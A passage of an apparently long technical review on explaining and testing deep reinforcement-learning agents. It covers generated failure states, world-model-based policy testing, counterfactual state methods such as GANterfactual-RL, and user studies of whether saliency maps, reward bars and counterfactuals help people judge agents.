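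Sixteen samples are also too few to rule much out. Even if collisions made up 17% of what the search could find, 16 independent samples would include none about 5% of the time.

The evidence that the agent is dangerous therefore comes only from the run among distracted pedestrians, and that run doesn't show the cause. The agent may not have recognised the danger, or it may have braked too late because it had never practised. Rupprecht and colleagues give no collision rate and don't compare the agent with one trained among distracted pedestrians, which might also hit some people who step out at the last moment. To test whether the agent recognises the danger, a researcher could place a person in front of the car in the simulator and read the agent's estimate of the state value.

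### Can the agent play on rebuilt frames?

Rupprecht and colleagues tested the generator by letting agents play while seeing only its copies of the real frames. If the copies preserve everything the agent needs, its score should stay the same. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Plain autoencoder | With saliency weighting | Full generator | Real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
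| Atlantis | 95 | 98 | 109 | 108 |
| Q*bert | 26 | 28 | 31 | 64 |

In Pong, the plain autoencoder tends to leave out the ball, which makes the agent lose. Saliency weighting recovers about half of the lost points, and the loss term that compares the agent's outputs on real and rebuilt frames recovers the rest. In Q*bert, the full generator improves on the plain one by only 5 points, and the agent still scores less than half of what it scores on real frames. The rebuilt frames lack something the agent needs, so the states found by a search in Q*bert may lack it too. Atlantis is a weak test because the agent keeps 88% of its score even with the plain autoencoder.

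A perfect score here doesn't guarantee an accurate picture, because training already rewards copies that give the right action values, even if the objects in them would mislead a person.

The test also uses only codes of real frames, while the search moves to other codes. The table doesn't cover Seaquest or the driving simulator, where the researchers found the weaknesses. They report that the generator draws reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, a game their agent had failed to learn, so a clear image suggests that the generator is good but doesn't show that the agent is competent.

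### New pixels and possible states

To show that the search can reach situations missing from the recordings, Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated sample with the most similar training frame, apparently in the driving simulator. They counted a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. More than 20% of pixels differed in 73% of samples, and more than 30% differed in 16% of samples.

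These figures show that the generator doesn't simply copy its training frames, but a frame full of noise would score even higher. A blurred copy of a training frame could also count as new. The researchers give no figure for real frames outside the training set, so it is unclear how much two ordinary moments of driving differ.

Counting pixels can also miss a new situation. Moving a four-pixel ball changes at most 8 of the 7,056 pixels in an Atari frame, or about 0.1%, but it may change which action is best.

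A generated state must also be one the game can produce. The search doesn't check this, and a weakness found on an impossible screen may never matter in play. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) warns that the codes of a standard autoencoder contain "holes", regions that decode into unrealistic states. The Gaussian penalty in Rupprecht and colleagues' method makes such holes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

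Searching for longer can produce a worse result. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studies planners that use a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next in an environment, to search for actions with good predicted outcomes. The planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, draws new ones like them, and repeats this 30 times. On some problems, an early plan worked in the simulator, but further search replaced it with one that scored well in the world model and failed in the simulator. None of the scores the researchers tried reliably separated failing plans from working ones. This search is over actions rather than codes for single screens, but in both cases the optimiser can exploit a learned model's errors.

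The remedy is to rebuild the generated situation in the real environment and run the agent there. For the few Atari games that ToyBox reimplements, a researcher could do this by setting the position of every object.

### How common is the flaw, and was the generator needed?

Generated samples can show that a flaw exists, but not how often it affects play. The samples come from a search for extreme cases, so if half of them show low oxygen, the agent doesn't necessarily spend half its time short of oxygen. Measuring how often the flaw affects play requires observing ordinary play. Rupprecht and colleagues say that suffocation was the major cause of death, but give no percentage.

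They also acknowledge that someone could have found the Seaquest flaw by going through the 10,000 recorded frames, but argue that looking at a handful of generated samples is much easier. That is true compared with looking at every frame, but a computer can rank recorded frames by the same target function and show the top few. The researchers didn't compare the two approaches or test whether other people find flaws faster with generated screens.

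One of their examples suggests that the recordings might have been enough without the generator. They took a generated Seaquest screen and looked up the recorded frame with the closest score on the target. The recorded frame showed the submarine in a similar situation, with the enemies in different places. For this screen, at least, the generator had rearranged a situation already in the recordings.

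### Letting a simulator decide what counts as a failure

Later searches for agents' failures come mostly from software testing and robotics. Typically, a model proposes a starting situation or a disturbance, and a simulator runs the agent to test whether it fails. This prevents impossible screens from being counted as failures, and the search no longer relies on the agent's own value estimates to identify what is dangerous.

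*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) shows why that second change matters. The researchers trained a policy to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. They first rewarded the policy for reaching states where the car's action values varied widely. This reward worked better than a simple heuristic, but it was poor at picking out dangerous driving. A separate network trained to classify situations as critical led the car to behave more dangerously.

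Generative models also help choose the tests. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) fits a model to earlier failures and samples new cases from it, because finding one failure of a well-trained agent can take more episodes than training did. *Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies* (2023) favours cases that end in new kinds of state. On five benchmarks, including driving and aircraft collision avoidance, it found more varied failures than earlier techniques, and the researchers used those failures to make the policies more robust.

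In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model generates sensor noise meant to make a car crash. In its best of four scenarios, 21.34% of its samples led to a collision, while the cross-entropy method, an older search that repeatedly samples around its best results, found none. In one of the other scenarios, the cross-entropy method caused collisions more often than the diffusion model. Since most of the diffusion model's samples didn't cause a crash even in its best scenario, each one still has to be checked in a simulator.

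These methods find failures without explaining them. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also extracts rules from the failed episodes. For an agent balancing a pole on a cart, the rules can be traced to ranges of position, speed and angle at which it tends to fail. The researchers acknowledge that the rules aren't enough to judge the risk of deploying an agent.

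### Imagining whole episodes

Each simulator run can take tens of seconds, so Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, use a world model to decide which tests are worth running. It learns from the log of the agent's training. Given a starting configuration, such as a parking layout or the shape of a road, it imagines how the episode would unfold, including what the agent would do. At each step $t$ it predicts the probability $\hat d_t$ that the episode ends there, provided it has lasted that long, and a failure score $\hat y_t$. The score for one imagined episode is

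$$s = \sum_t S_{t-1}\,\hat d_t\,\hat y_t, \qquad S_t = \prod_{u \le t}(1-\hat d_u), \qquad S_0 = 1$$

Suppose an episode has three steps, and its probabilities of ending at each step, if it gets that far, are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The overall chances that it ends at each step are then 10%, 45% and 45%. If the failure scores at those steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the weighted total is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56. The method averages this total over several imagined episodes and sends the configurations with the highest averages to the simulator.

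The table gives the average number of new failures that each approach found in 50 simulator runs. The first two columns use ten models together and the best search algorithm for each.

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival predictor | Best existing tool or random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

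DreamTest's lead over the best competing method was statistically significant for parking and driving, but not for the humanoid. The lead also depended on the search method. With a genetic algorithm, which mutates known failures, DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in the driving task, but 33.0 of these were exact repeats of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new.

Xu and colleagues count a failure as new if, after rounding to four decimal places, its configuration differs in any number from that of every logged failure. A tiny change to a known failure would therefore count as new, just as a small change in shading could make a generated screen count as new. For this reason, they also grouped the failures by how the agent behaved. DreamTest generally covered more groups than competing methods, though again not with the genetic algorithm in the driving task.

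The imagined episodes only approximate real ones. The model imitates the agent instead of running its network, and in the driving task it accounts for 64% of the variation in the agent's actions. That is good enough for ranking tests, because the final results come from the simulator, but not for explaining why the agent crashed. Xu and colleagues leave it to future work to turn imagined episodes into readable failure reports.

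Such methods have also had little independent checking. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) notes that few works compare policy-testing techniques or verify their findings, and that nobody had published a replication before. It re-examines MDPFuzz, one of the tools that Xu and colleagues compared with DreamTest. MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure per 50 runs in both parking and driving.

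### Watching robots fail in generated video

World models can also produce video that a person can inspect, which brings them closer to generated screens as a form of explanation. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team used a video model to test robot policies that had learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. An image editor added new objects or backgrounds to a photograph of the scene, and the video model predicted what the robot's cameras would see as the robot acted.

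In the videos, a robot asked to pick up an unfamiliar object often went for a familiar one. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana. The team also found potentially unsafe behaviours in edited scenes and reproduced examples with real robots and objects. Rupprecht and colleagues' empty-road example lacks this kind of check. Over 1,600 real trials, the video model ranked policies fairly accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

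A world model can predict how often a policy fails and still be wrong about how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in ordinary simulators. In one example, the robot in the simulator picked up a cloth and dropped it, while the robot in the world model tried to grasp the basket. Both runs count as failures, but the first suggests a weak grip and the second a misunderstanding of the task. On a set of two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average.

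The researchers also picked pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving an object, made a policy much less successful. In 95.2% of the tests on the two-armed tasks, the world models understated the change in success rate. Someone who searched only inside these models could easily conclude that a policy copes with a change that actually makes it fail.

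## What would have to change for the agent to act differently?

People who ask why an agent moved left often want to know why it didn't move right. A counterfactual state shows them a slightly altered frame on which the agent would have moved right. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea for agents that play from images in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, they look for a state $s'$ close to $s$ in which the agent's most probable action is a different action $a'$.

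When a saliency map of Ms. Pac-Man highlights a ghost, it shows that the ghost affects the output, but not how the ghost would have to change for the agent to move differently. The ghost might have to disappear, turn blue or be one corridor further away. A counterfactual state shows one such change. Rupprecht and colleagues' search also produces whole frames, but it starts from a random code, so its results aren't based on a moment the viewer has watched.

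### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* gives the full method. An encoder $E$ compresses a frame into 16 numbers. A generator $G$ rebuilds the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities $\pi(s)$, and training lowers the error

$$L_{AE} = \lVert G(E(s), \pi(s)) - s \rVert^2$$

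averaged over recorded frames. To make a counterfactual state, the researchers keep the 16 numbers, change the action probabilities, and let the generator draw the result.

With this loss alone, the method fails. The 16 numbers can carry everything the generator needs, so it ignores the probabilities, and changing them doesn't change the picture. The researchers therefore add a third network, the discriminator $D$, which learns to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers. The encoder learns to prevent this by lowering an adversarial loss:

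$$L_{Adv} = -\lambda\, H\big(D(E(s))\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. To maximize it, the encoder has to remove the information that reveals the action, so the generator can get that information only from the action probabilities it receives.

Suppose a Space Invaders agent shoots whenever its ship is directly below an alien. The 16 numbers can still encode the barriers and most of the aliens, but not whether the ship is lined up for a shot. The generator has to infer that from the probability of shooting, so raising that probability makes it draw the ship under an alien.

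The weight $\lambda$ strongly affects how much the frame changes. In one Space Invaders example, low values gave almost imperceptible changes and high values gave distorted frames. The researchers used 50 for most agents, but 100 for one agent to make its changes visible. Comparing two agents by how much their frames change would therefore be misleading.

This method also has trouble with small objects. Rupprecht and colleagues gave important pixels more weight, but this method instead ignores any pixel whose brightness is already within 2 levels, out of 255, of the correct value. This stops the background from dominating the training, though shots in Space Invaders still disappear occasionally.

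### Searching for a nearby representation

To request a new action, the method searches for action probabilities that the agent could plausibly output. Setting the new action's probability to 1 would be simpler, but the agent may never output such probabilities, and the generator may then draw an unrealistic frame.

It does this in the agent's last hidden layer, whose 256 activations $A(s)$ determine the action. Most combinations of 256 numbers never occur in play, so the researchers train a second autoencoder, called a Wasserstein autoencoder, to compress the activations into a 128-number code. Its training keeps similar activations close together and leaves fewer gaps between them. With $E_w$ and $D_w$ as its encoder and decoder, the search looks for the code

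$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \lVert z - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z), a')\big)$$

The first term keeps the code close to that of the original frame. The second term falls as the new action becomes more probable, from −0.11 at 10% to −0.69 at 50% and −2.30 at 90%. Gradient descent finds the code, and the agent's output layer turns the decoded activations into action probabilities. The generator then combines these probabilities with the original 16 numbers to draw the frame.

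The formula only loosely matches the aim of a minimal change. The second term has no lower limit, so the search can keep moving after the new action has become the most probable one. Going from 90% to 99% lowers that term by another 2.30, enough to offset the penalty for a large move. The second term also has little effect when the new action is unlikely, because its slope with respect to that action's logit equals the action's probability. At a probability of 0.1%, the term gives the search almost no push. This may be one reason for the researchers' finding that many new actions left the picture unchanged. For their user studies, they chose the action that required the largest change in the code, so the viewers didn't see the smallest change that would have altered the agent's action.

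Some of the results are easy to interpret. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to recolour its squares, the agent would have hopped up and to the left if the square up and to the right had already been coloured. In Seaquest, an extra enemy on the left would have made the submarine turn around and fire. Another generated Seaquest frame contains two submarines, which no training frame did. The generator had apparently drawn the submarine in both its old and new positions.

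The method also passed a test with a known answer. The researchers trained a Space Invaders agent with its ship masked out of the input, so the ship's position could not affect the agent's actions. None of the counterfactual states they generated for this agent moved the ship. Like the hint-pixel experiment, this test covers only one clear-cut fact about an agent.

### Do the frames look real?

To test whether the generated frames looked real, Olson and colleagues asked 30 non-experts in machine learning to play Space Invaders for five minutes. Each person then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten images came from the game, ten from the method, and ten from an ablated version that generated frames directly from the agent's hidden layer, without the encoder, discriminator or second autoencoder.

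| Source of the images | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ablated model | 1.93 |
| Full method | 4.00 |
| Real game | 4.97 |

The low score of the ablated model shows why searching the agent's raw activations isn't enough. The model could reconstruct real frames accurately, but it produced incoherent images once the search had changed the activations.

The difference in realism ratings between the full method and the real game was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). That doesn't show that people found them equally realistic, and a gap of almost one point on a six-point scale suggests they didn't. The 2021 paper reports the same three averages but different training settings, with a $\lambda$ of 50 instead of 20 and 25 million steps of play instead of 40 million, so it is unclear whether the ratings apply to the final version of the method.

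The ratings would also be just as high if the agent ignored every change in the pictures. The method never feeds the finished frame back to the agent. The search makes the new action more probable for the decoded activations, but the generator may draw a frame that produces different activations in the agent.

### Translating frames from one action to another

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler, Olson and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler way to generate states meant to change the agent's action, and tested whether the agent takes the new action in those states. Their method groups recorded frames by the action the agent chose and treats each group as a type of image. It then translates a frame from one type to another, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the field behind it.

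For the translation they use StarGAN, an existing network for converting images between several types. Its generator receives a frame and the desired action. A discriminator learns both to tell real frames from generated ones and to guess which action the agent would take. The generator has to produce frames that pass as real, and it also has to lower two further losses:

$$L_{cls} = -\log D_{cls}\big(a' \mid G(s,a')\big), \qquad L_{rec} = \big\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \big\rVert_1$$

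The first loss is low when the discriminator associates the new frame with the desired action. The second loss penalises any difference between the original frame and the result of translating it to the new action and back. The second loss counts ten times as much as the first in training.

Both losses only approximate what a counterfactual state requires. The discriminator learns which frames go with which actions, and it can learn coincidental associations. If an agent usually moves up on the left side of the maze, moving Pac-Man there may be enough for the discriminator to accept the frame as an example of "up", even though his position isn't what makes the agent go up. The second loss never compares the new frame with the original, so a large change adds nothing to this loss if the generator can undo it. Removing a ghost, however, increases the loss unless the new frame keeps some trace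 of where the ghost was.

The researchers' opening example shows what a good result looks like. Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner, either because a ghost is nearby or because the agent hasn't recognised the path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path. The researchers conclude that the agent is afraid of the ghost, but the two frames support only the narrower claim that the ghost's presence changes the move.

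The method needs only frames and the action the agent chose for each, so it works without access to the agent's weights. Agents repeat themselves and use some actions much more than others, so the researchers removed duplicate frames and evened out the number of frames per action. Without these steps, the share of frames that produced the desired action fell from 59% to 45% for one agent.

### How often does the action change?

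Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on five agents. Three play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards: the normal score, points only for power pills, or a point for every step survived. The other two are Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders agents, one normal and one unable to see its ship. Each cell of the table gives the newer method's result first, then the older one's.

| Agent | Desired action achieved | Colour values left unchanged | Seconds per frame |
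|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal score | 59% / 28% | 73% / 33% | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 49% / 20% | 70% / 32% | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Pac-Man, survival | 46% / 20% | 45% / 32% | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% / 18% | 97% / 89% | 0.011 / 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, ship unseen | 53% / 17% | 96% / 94% | 0.011 / 0.020 |

The newer method did better on every measure. It is faster because it runs the generator once, while the older method searches for a code each time. Both methods left the ship unchanged for the agent that couldn't see it, and sometimes changed it for the normal agent.

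The older method's success rates are close to chance. A random action would match the desired one 20% of the time for these Pac-Man agents, which have five actions, and 17% of the time for the Space Invaders agents, which have six. Even with the newer method, between 30% and 54% of the pictures don't meet the definition of a counterfactual state. Someone using either method should run the agent on each picture and discard those that fail.

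The test may have lowered the scores. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, but each method generates only one. Huber and colleagues copied it three times to fill the input, so everything seemed to stand still. They don't report how often the agents kept their original action when given four copies of the original frame, which would show how much of the failure comes from the missing motion. They also trained the older method with its published settings, although the best $\lambda$ varies between agents.

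### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network's output changes. It fits the definition of a counterfactual state very well, because a tiny change produces a new action, but it doesn't show the viewer anything about the game. The 2021 paper gives this as a reason not to score pictures by the probability of the new action. The objection is sound, but a counterfactual state must still produce the new action, so it makes sense to measure that probability along with other things.

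The figures for the Pac-Man agent with the normal score suggest that the problem could be real. The newer method altered 27% of the colour values, but the average change across the whole picture was only 0.3% of the full range, so the altered values changed by about 1% on average, or 3 levels out of 255. Most of these changes must have been invisible, even if a few pixels changed a lot. For the normal Space Invaders agent, the altered values changed by about 7% on average, so more of the change was probably visible.

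Neither method uses the agent's gradient to change the pixels, which is the usual way to create an adversarial example deliberately. This makes an adversarial example less likely, but it doesn't show whether the agent responds to the missing ghost or to the faint differences elsewhere. A researcher could test this by restoring every pixel that changed too little to see and running the agent again. If the agent returns to its original action, the visible change alone wasn't enough to explain the new one. Neither paper reports this test.

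### Could the altered state occur in play?

Picking a state from a recording guarantees that it is possible. The 2021 paper searched 25 million recorded frames for ones where the agent acted differently, and chose the one whose hidden activations were closest to the original's. The chosen frames were often not close to the original. In some, many enemies had appeared or vanished, or the game had restarted, so a viewer couldn't tell which difference mattered.

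RACCER tries sequences of actions in a simulator to find states that the agent could reach. It prioritizes states that take few steps to reach, that the agent's own policy is likely to lead to, and that the same actions reach reliably despite randomness. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which they adapted to work with lists of numbers instead of images. Their agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, and its input has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

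| Method | Training time | Time per explanation | States that obey the rules | Sparsity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 50,000 s | Under 1 ms | 82% | 0.69 |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 s | 100% | 0.31 |
| RACCER, evolutionary search forwards | None | 35 s | 100% | 0.57 |
| RACCER, evolutionary search from an earlier state | None | 71 s | 100% | 0.59 |

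The rules in the fourth column are simple, for example that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. Of the states GANterfactual-RL generated, 18% broke at least one rule. Some of the other 82% may be impossible too, because a state can stay within the stations' capacities and still combine numbers that never occur together. RACCER's states come from running the simulator, so they satisfy the rules automatically.

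Because GANterfactual-RL has to be trained first, it saves time overall compared with the fastest version of RACCER only after about 1,400 explanations. All four methods found a counterfactual state for 99% of the original states, but any change in the agent's action counted as a success. Producing a particular action is much harder, so this result can't be compared with the 46% to 70% on Atari.

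Whether a generated state needs to be reachable depends on what the viewer wants to know. The clearest way to find out whether a ghost caused Pac-Man's detour is to compare the original state with the same maze without the ghost, even if no moves could make the ghost vanish at that moment. A state that the agent can reach a few steps later may differ in several ways at once. Reachable states are more useful for showing what could happen next, or what an operator could have done differently.

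### What the agent would have expected to see

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for people who can rearrange an agent's surroundings but can't retrain it. The agent already has a world model that predicts the results of its actions. The method adds a reverse world model, trained on the same recordings played backwards, which predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action between them.

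The user names the action they expected. The forward model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model uses that prediction to generate a state that could have come before it. The user sees this generated state next to the real one. For example, if a robot walks past a stove it should have used, the generated picture may show the stove in a different place.

It isn't obvious why this should produce a state in which the agent would choose the expected action. The forward prediction starts from the real state, so a perfect reverse model could reproduce that state. The generated state differs because the reverse model has learned from the agent's training, where the expected action usually followed certain kinds of state. Its output is therefore closer to a typical state in which the agent took that action than to a state that would make the agent take it. Singh and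 colleagues don't report running the agent on the generated states to check which action it chooses.

Their experiment made this difference hard to notice. They trained four agents to make coffee in a small grid world with a fixed layout, deliberately overfitting them, and then removed, moved or blocked an object. The right answer in every case was a picture of the familiar layout, which a model could have produced by memorising it, without representing the policy. The pictures did help people find what had changed. An agent trained in varied surroundings has no single layout to expect, so the method would need to be tested directly on such agents.

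### Changing the actions instead of the state

When an agent controls an insulin pump, a doctor may care less about what would have changed one dose than about which doses would have worked better. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, start from a recorded sequence of actions and look for a similar sequence that earns more reward from the same starting state. They measure the difference between the two sequences as

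$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2, while changing one from 0.02 to 0.04 adds about 1, because the measure counts changes relative to the original dose. If the original dose was zero, even a tiny new dose can count as an enormous change.

The method trains a new policy to maximise the total reward minus a multiple of $D$. In one example covering an hour of simulated glucose control, the new policy raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 with a difference of 1.13. A doctor can also impose rules, such as a fixed dose of 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

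In a simulated moon landing, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test recordings. Rerunning the original agent from the same starting states found a better one for 61%, so many recordings were easy to improve on. Each test set contained only 12 recordings of 20 steps. When the researchers required the engines to stay off at low sideways speeds, the method's success rate fell to 31%.

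These sequences can show that a better course of action was available, but not why the agent didn't take it. A newly trained network chooses the better doses without using the original network. A doctor might learn that a slightly larger dose would have kept the patient's glucose in range, but not whether the original network had failed to account for a meal or given too little weight to the insulin's delayed effect.

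## Do these explanations help people judge an agent?

An explanation can match what a network computes and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether people judge agents better with explanations than without by giving them tasks such as picking the sounder of two agents, predicting an agent's next move or describing its strategy. Explanations have helped people most with finding flaws that researchers built into the agents, and least with predicting what an agent will do.

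### Picking the sound agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents that play almost identically. One relied on pixels at the top of the screen that indicated an expert's move, and the other had learned from the game itself. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| | Sound agent | Agent using the hints | Can't tell |
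|---|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Videos with maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the sound agent rose from 11 to 18. Because everyone saw the plain videos first, the study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of a second viewing. Asking the same question twice can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. The maps probably had some effect, since students who switched generally said it was because the other agent attended to "the green dots". But 21 students named the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information, so at least three of them read the map correctly and still didn't choose the sound agent.

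*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* describes a similar study with a comparison group. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes. They then watched one video of a normal agent and one of an agent that couldn't see its own ship, and said which one was malfunctioning. Next they examined ten explanations for each agent and marked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states as explanations, and the other half saw the most similar recorded frames in which the agent acted differently. After seeing a chart of their own answers, the participants chose again which agent was malfunctioning.

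| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Can't tell before | Can't tell after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Recorded frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 2 | 7 |

Both groups followed the same steps, so a second attempt alone can't explain why 27 people were right in one group and only 14 in the other. Before seeing the generated states, nobody in the first group could say what the faulty agent failed to detect, but 60% could afterwards.

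The paper also says that both kinds of explanation made people significantly better at finding the faulty agent, but its own counts contradict this for the recorded frames. A test for any difference between the earlier and later answers gives almost exactly the reported p-value of 0.0009. Most of that difference comes from the rise in "can't tell" answers, so the recorded frames changed people's answers without improving them.

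### Planted flaws and unknown flaws

In both studies, the researchers introduced the flaw themselves and gave participants a sound agent for comparison. In the Space Invaders study, they also told participants that one agent had a malfunction and listed four objects it might be blind to.

Olson and colleagues chose to hide the ship from the faulty agent after trying several other flaws. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers, so people could spot both flaws by watching. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. Hiding the enemies left the agent unable to play well. Blindness to the ship was hard to notice in play but easy to find with counterfactual states, because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's pictures. If an agent saw everything but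 aimed at the wrong enemies, its pictures would have no motionless object for people to notice.

Someone inspecting a real agent doesn't know whether it has a flaw, or of what kind, and usually has no sound version to compare it with. An accidental flaw in a study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gives an idea of how much harder this is. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each decision. They explained its choices with reward bars, which split an action value by type of reward:

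$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q_c$ counts only rewards of type $c$, such as rewards for damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one. An attack's action value of 50 might be the sum of 90 points for harming enemies and −40 for harming friends. Comparing the bars of two actions shows which kinds of reward made the agent prefer one over the other. The agent has to learn the separate values during training, so researchers can't add the bars to an ordinary agent afterwards.

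The bars showed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its own side, even when it attacked enemies. This was a mistake, because after training the agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. The researchers traced the mistake to the learning algorithm, which had estimated the values while the agent was still making random moves, some of which hit friends. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the mistake, and all eight had seen the bars. This is good evidence that the bars helped, but about seven in eight of those who saw them missed the mistake. The researchers had asked participants to describe how the agent worked, not to look for mistakes, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the 90% who found the faulty Space Invaders agent.

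### Predicting the next move

Anderson and colleagues divided their participants, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI, into four groups. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. The maps showed how each bar changed when the researchers altered a property of an object, such as by turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which target the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received.

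No group got better at predicting over the 14 decisions. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, all four groups did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. Some people with both tried to take everything into account, while someone without explanations could correctly predict an attack on the weakest enemy. Using both explanations also added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

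An earlier test of object saliency, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found that the maps helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's behaviour no more than plain screenshots did. Success varied widely between scenes, so the average may hide some in which the maps helped. Participants could match maps to the right scenes fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5.

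Prediction is a hard test because an agent can play well in ways that people don't expect, which is why Olson and colleagues avoided it. But people mainly use explanations to predict what an agent will do, so these poor results matter. A saliency map shows what influenced one decision, and people still have to work out a rule that covers the next decision.

### Describing a strategy

Explanations helped more when Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked. They scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. People who saw both saliency maps and bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars had a significant effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive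 (p = 0.086).

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both maps and bars for a significant improvement over no explanation. This doesn't show that maps add anything to bars, which would take a direct comparison between people who saw both and people who saw only bars. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants had seen maps, so we would expect seven or eight by chance, and the difference is only weak evidence that maps and bars convey different things.

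The choice of moments to explain can matter more than the explanation itself. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 133 people recruited online and three Pac-Man agents. One agent played for the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. For each agent, participants watched a summary of five moments, each with the ten steps before and after it. The researchers picked the moments either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for varied states with a large gap between action values. For half the groups, they overlaid saliency maps made with relevance propagation.

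People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent than people who saw random moments, and they were also more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference on any task, though people tended to describe the agents' strategies best when they saw both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments and maps. For example, people with maps were more likely to recognise that the agents relied on Pac-Man's own position.

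Most participants didn't mention using the maps when they justified their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant." Another didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area. Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest that maps are hard to follow in a moving video, and that maps of an agent's decisions are harder to interpret than maps of an image classifier's. A person who sees a highlighted ghost still has to work out how it affects the agent's plans.

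Counterfactual states did better on a similar task. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues showed people five important moments for each of three Pac-Man agents and asked which object mattered most to the agent's strategy. One agent pursued blue ghosts, one pursued power pills, and one avoided ordinary ghosts. The first group of participants saw only the original frames, the second also saw counterfactual states from Olson and colleagues' method, and the third saw states from GANterfactual-RL. The groups averaged 0.8, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3, respectively.

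The newer method's advantage over no explanation was significant (p = 0.001), but the scores were low. A person who answered "ordinary ghosts" for every agent would have scored 1. The groups also became less comparable after the researchers removed participants who had ignored the counterfactual states, given nonsensical answers or hurried. This left 23 of 30 people in the newer method's group and all 30 in the group with no explanations. People who saw no explanations couldn't be removed for ignoring them, so the average effort may have been higher in the newer method's group.

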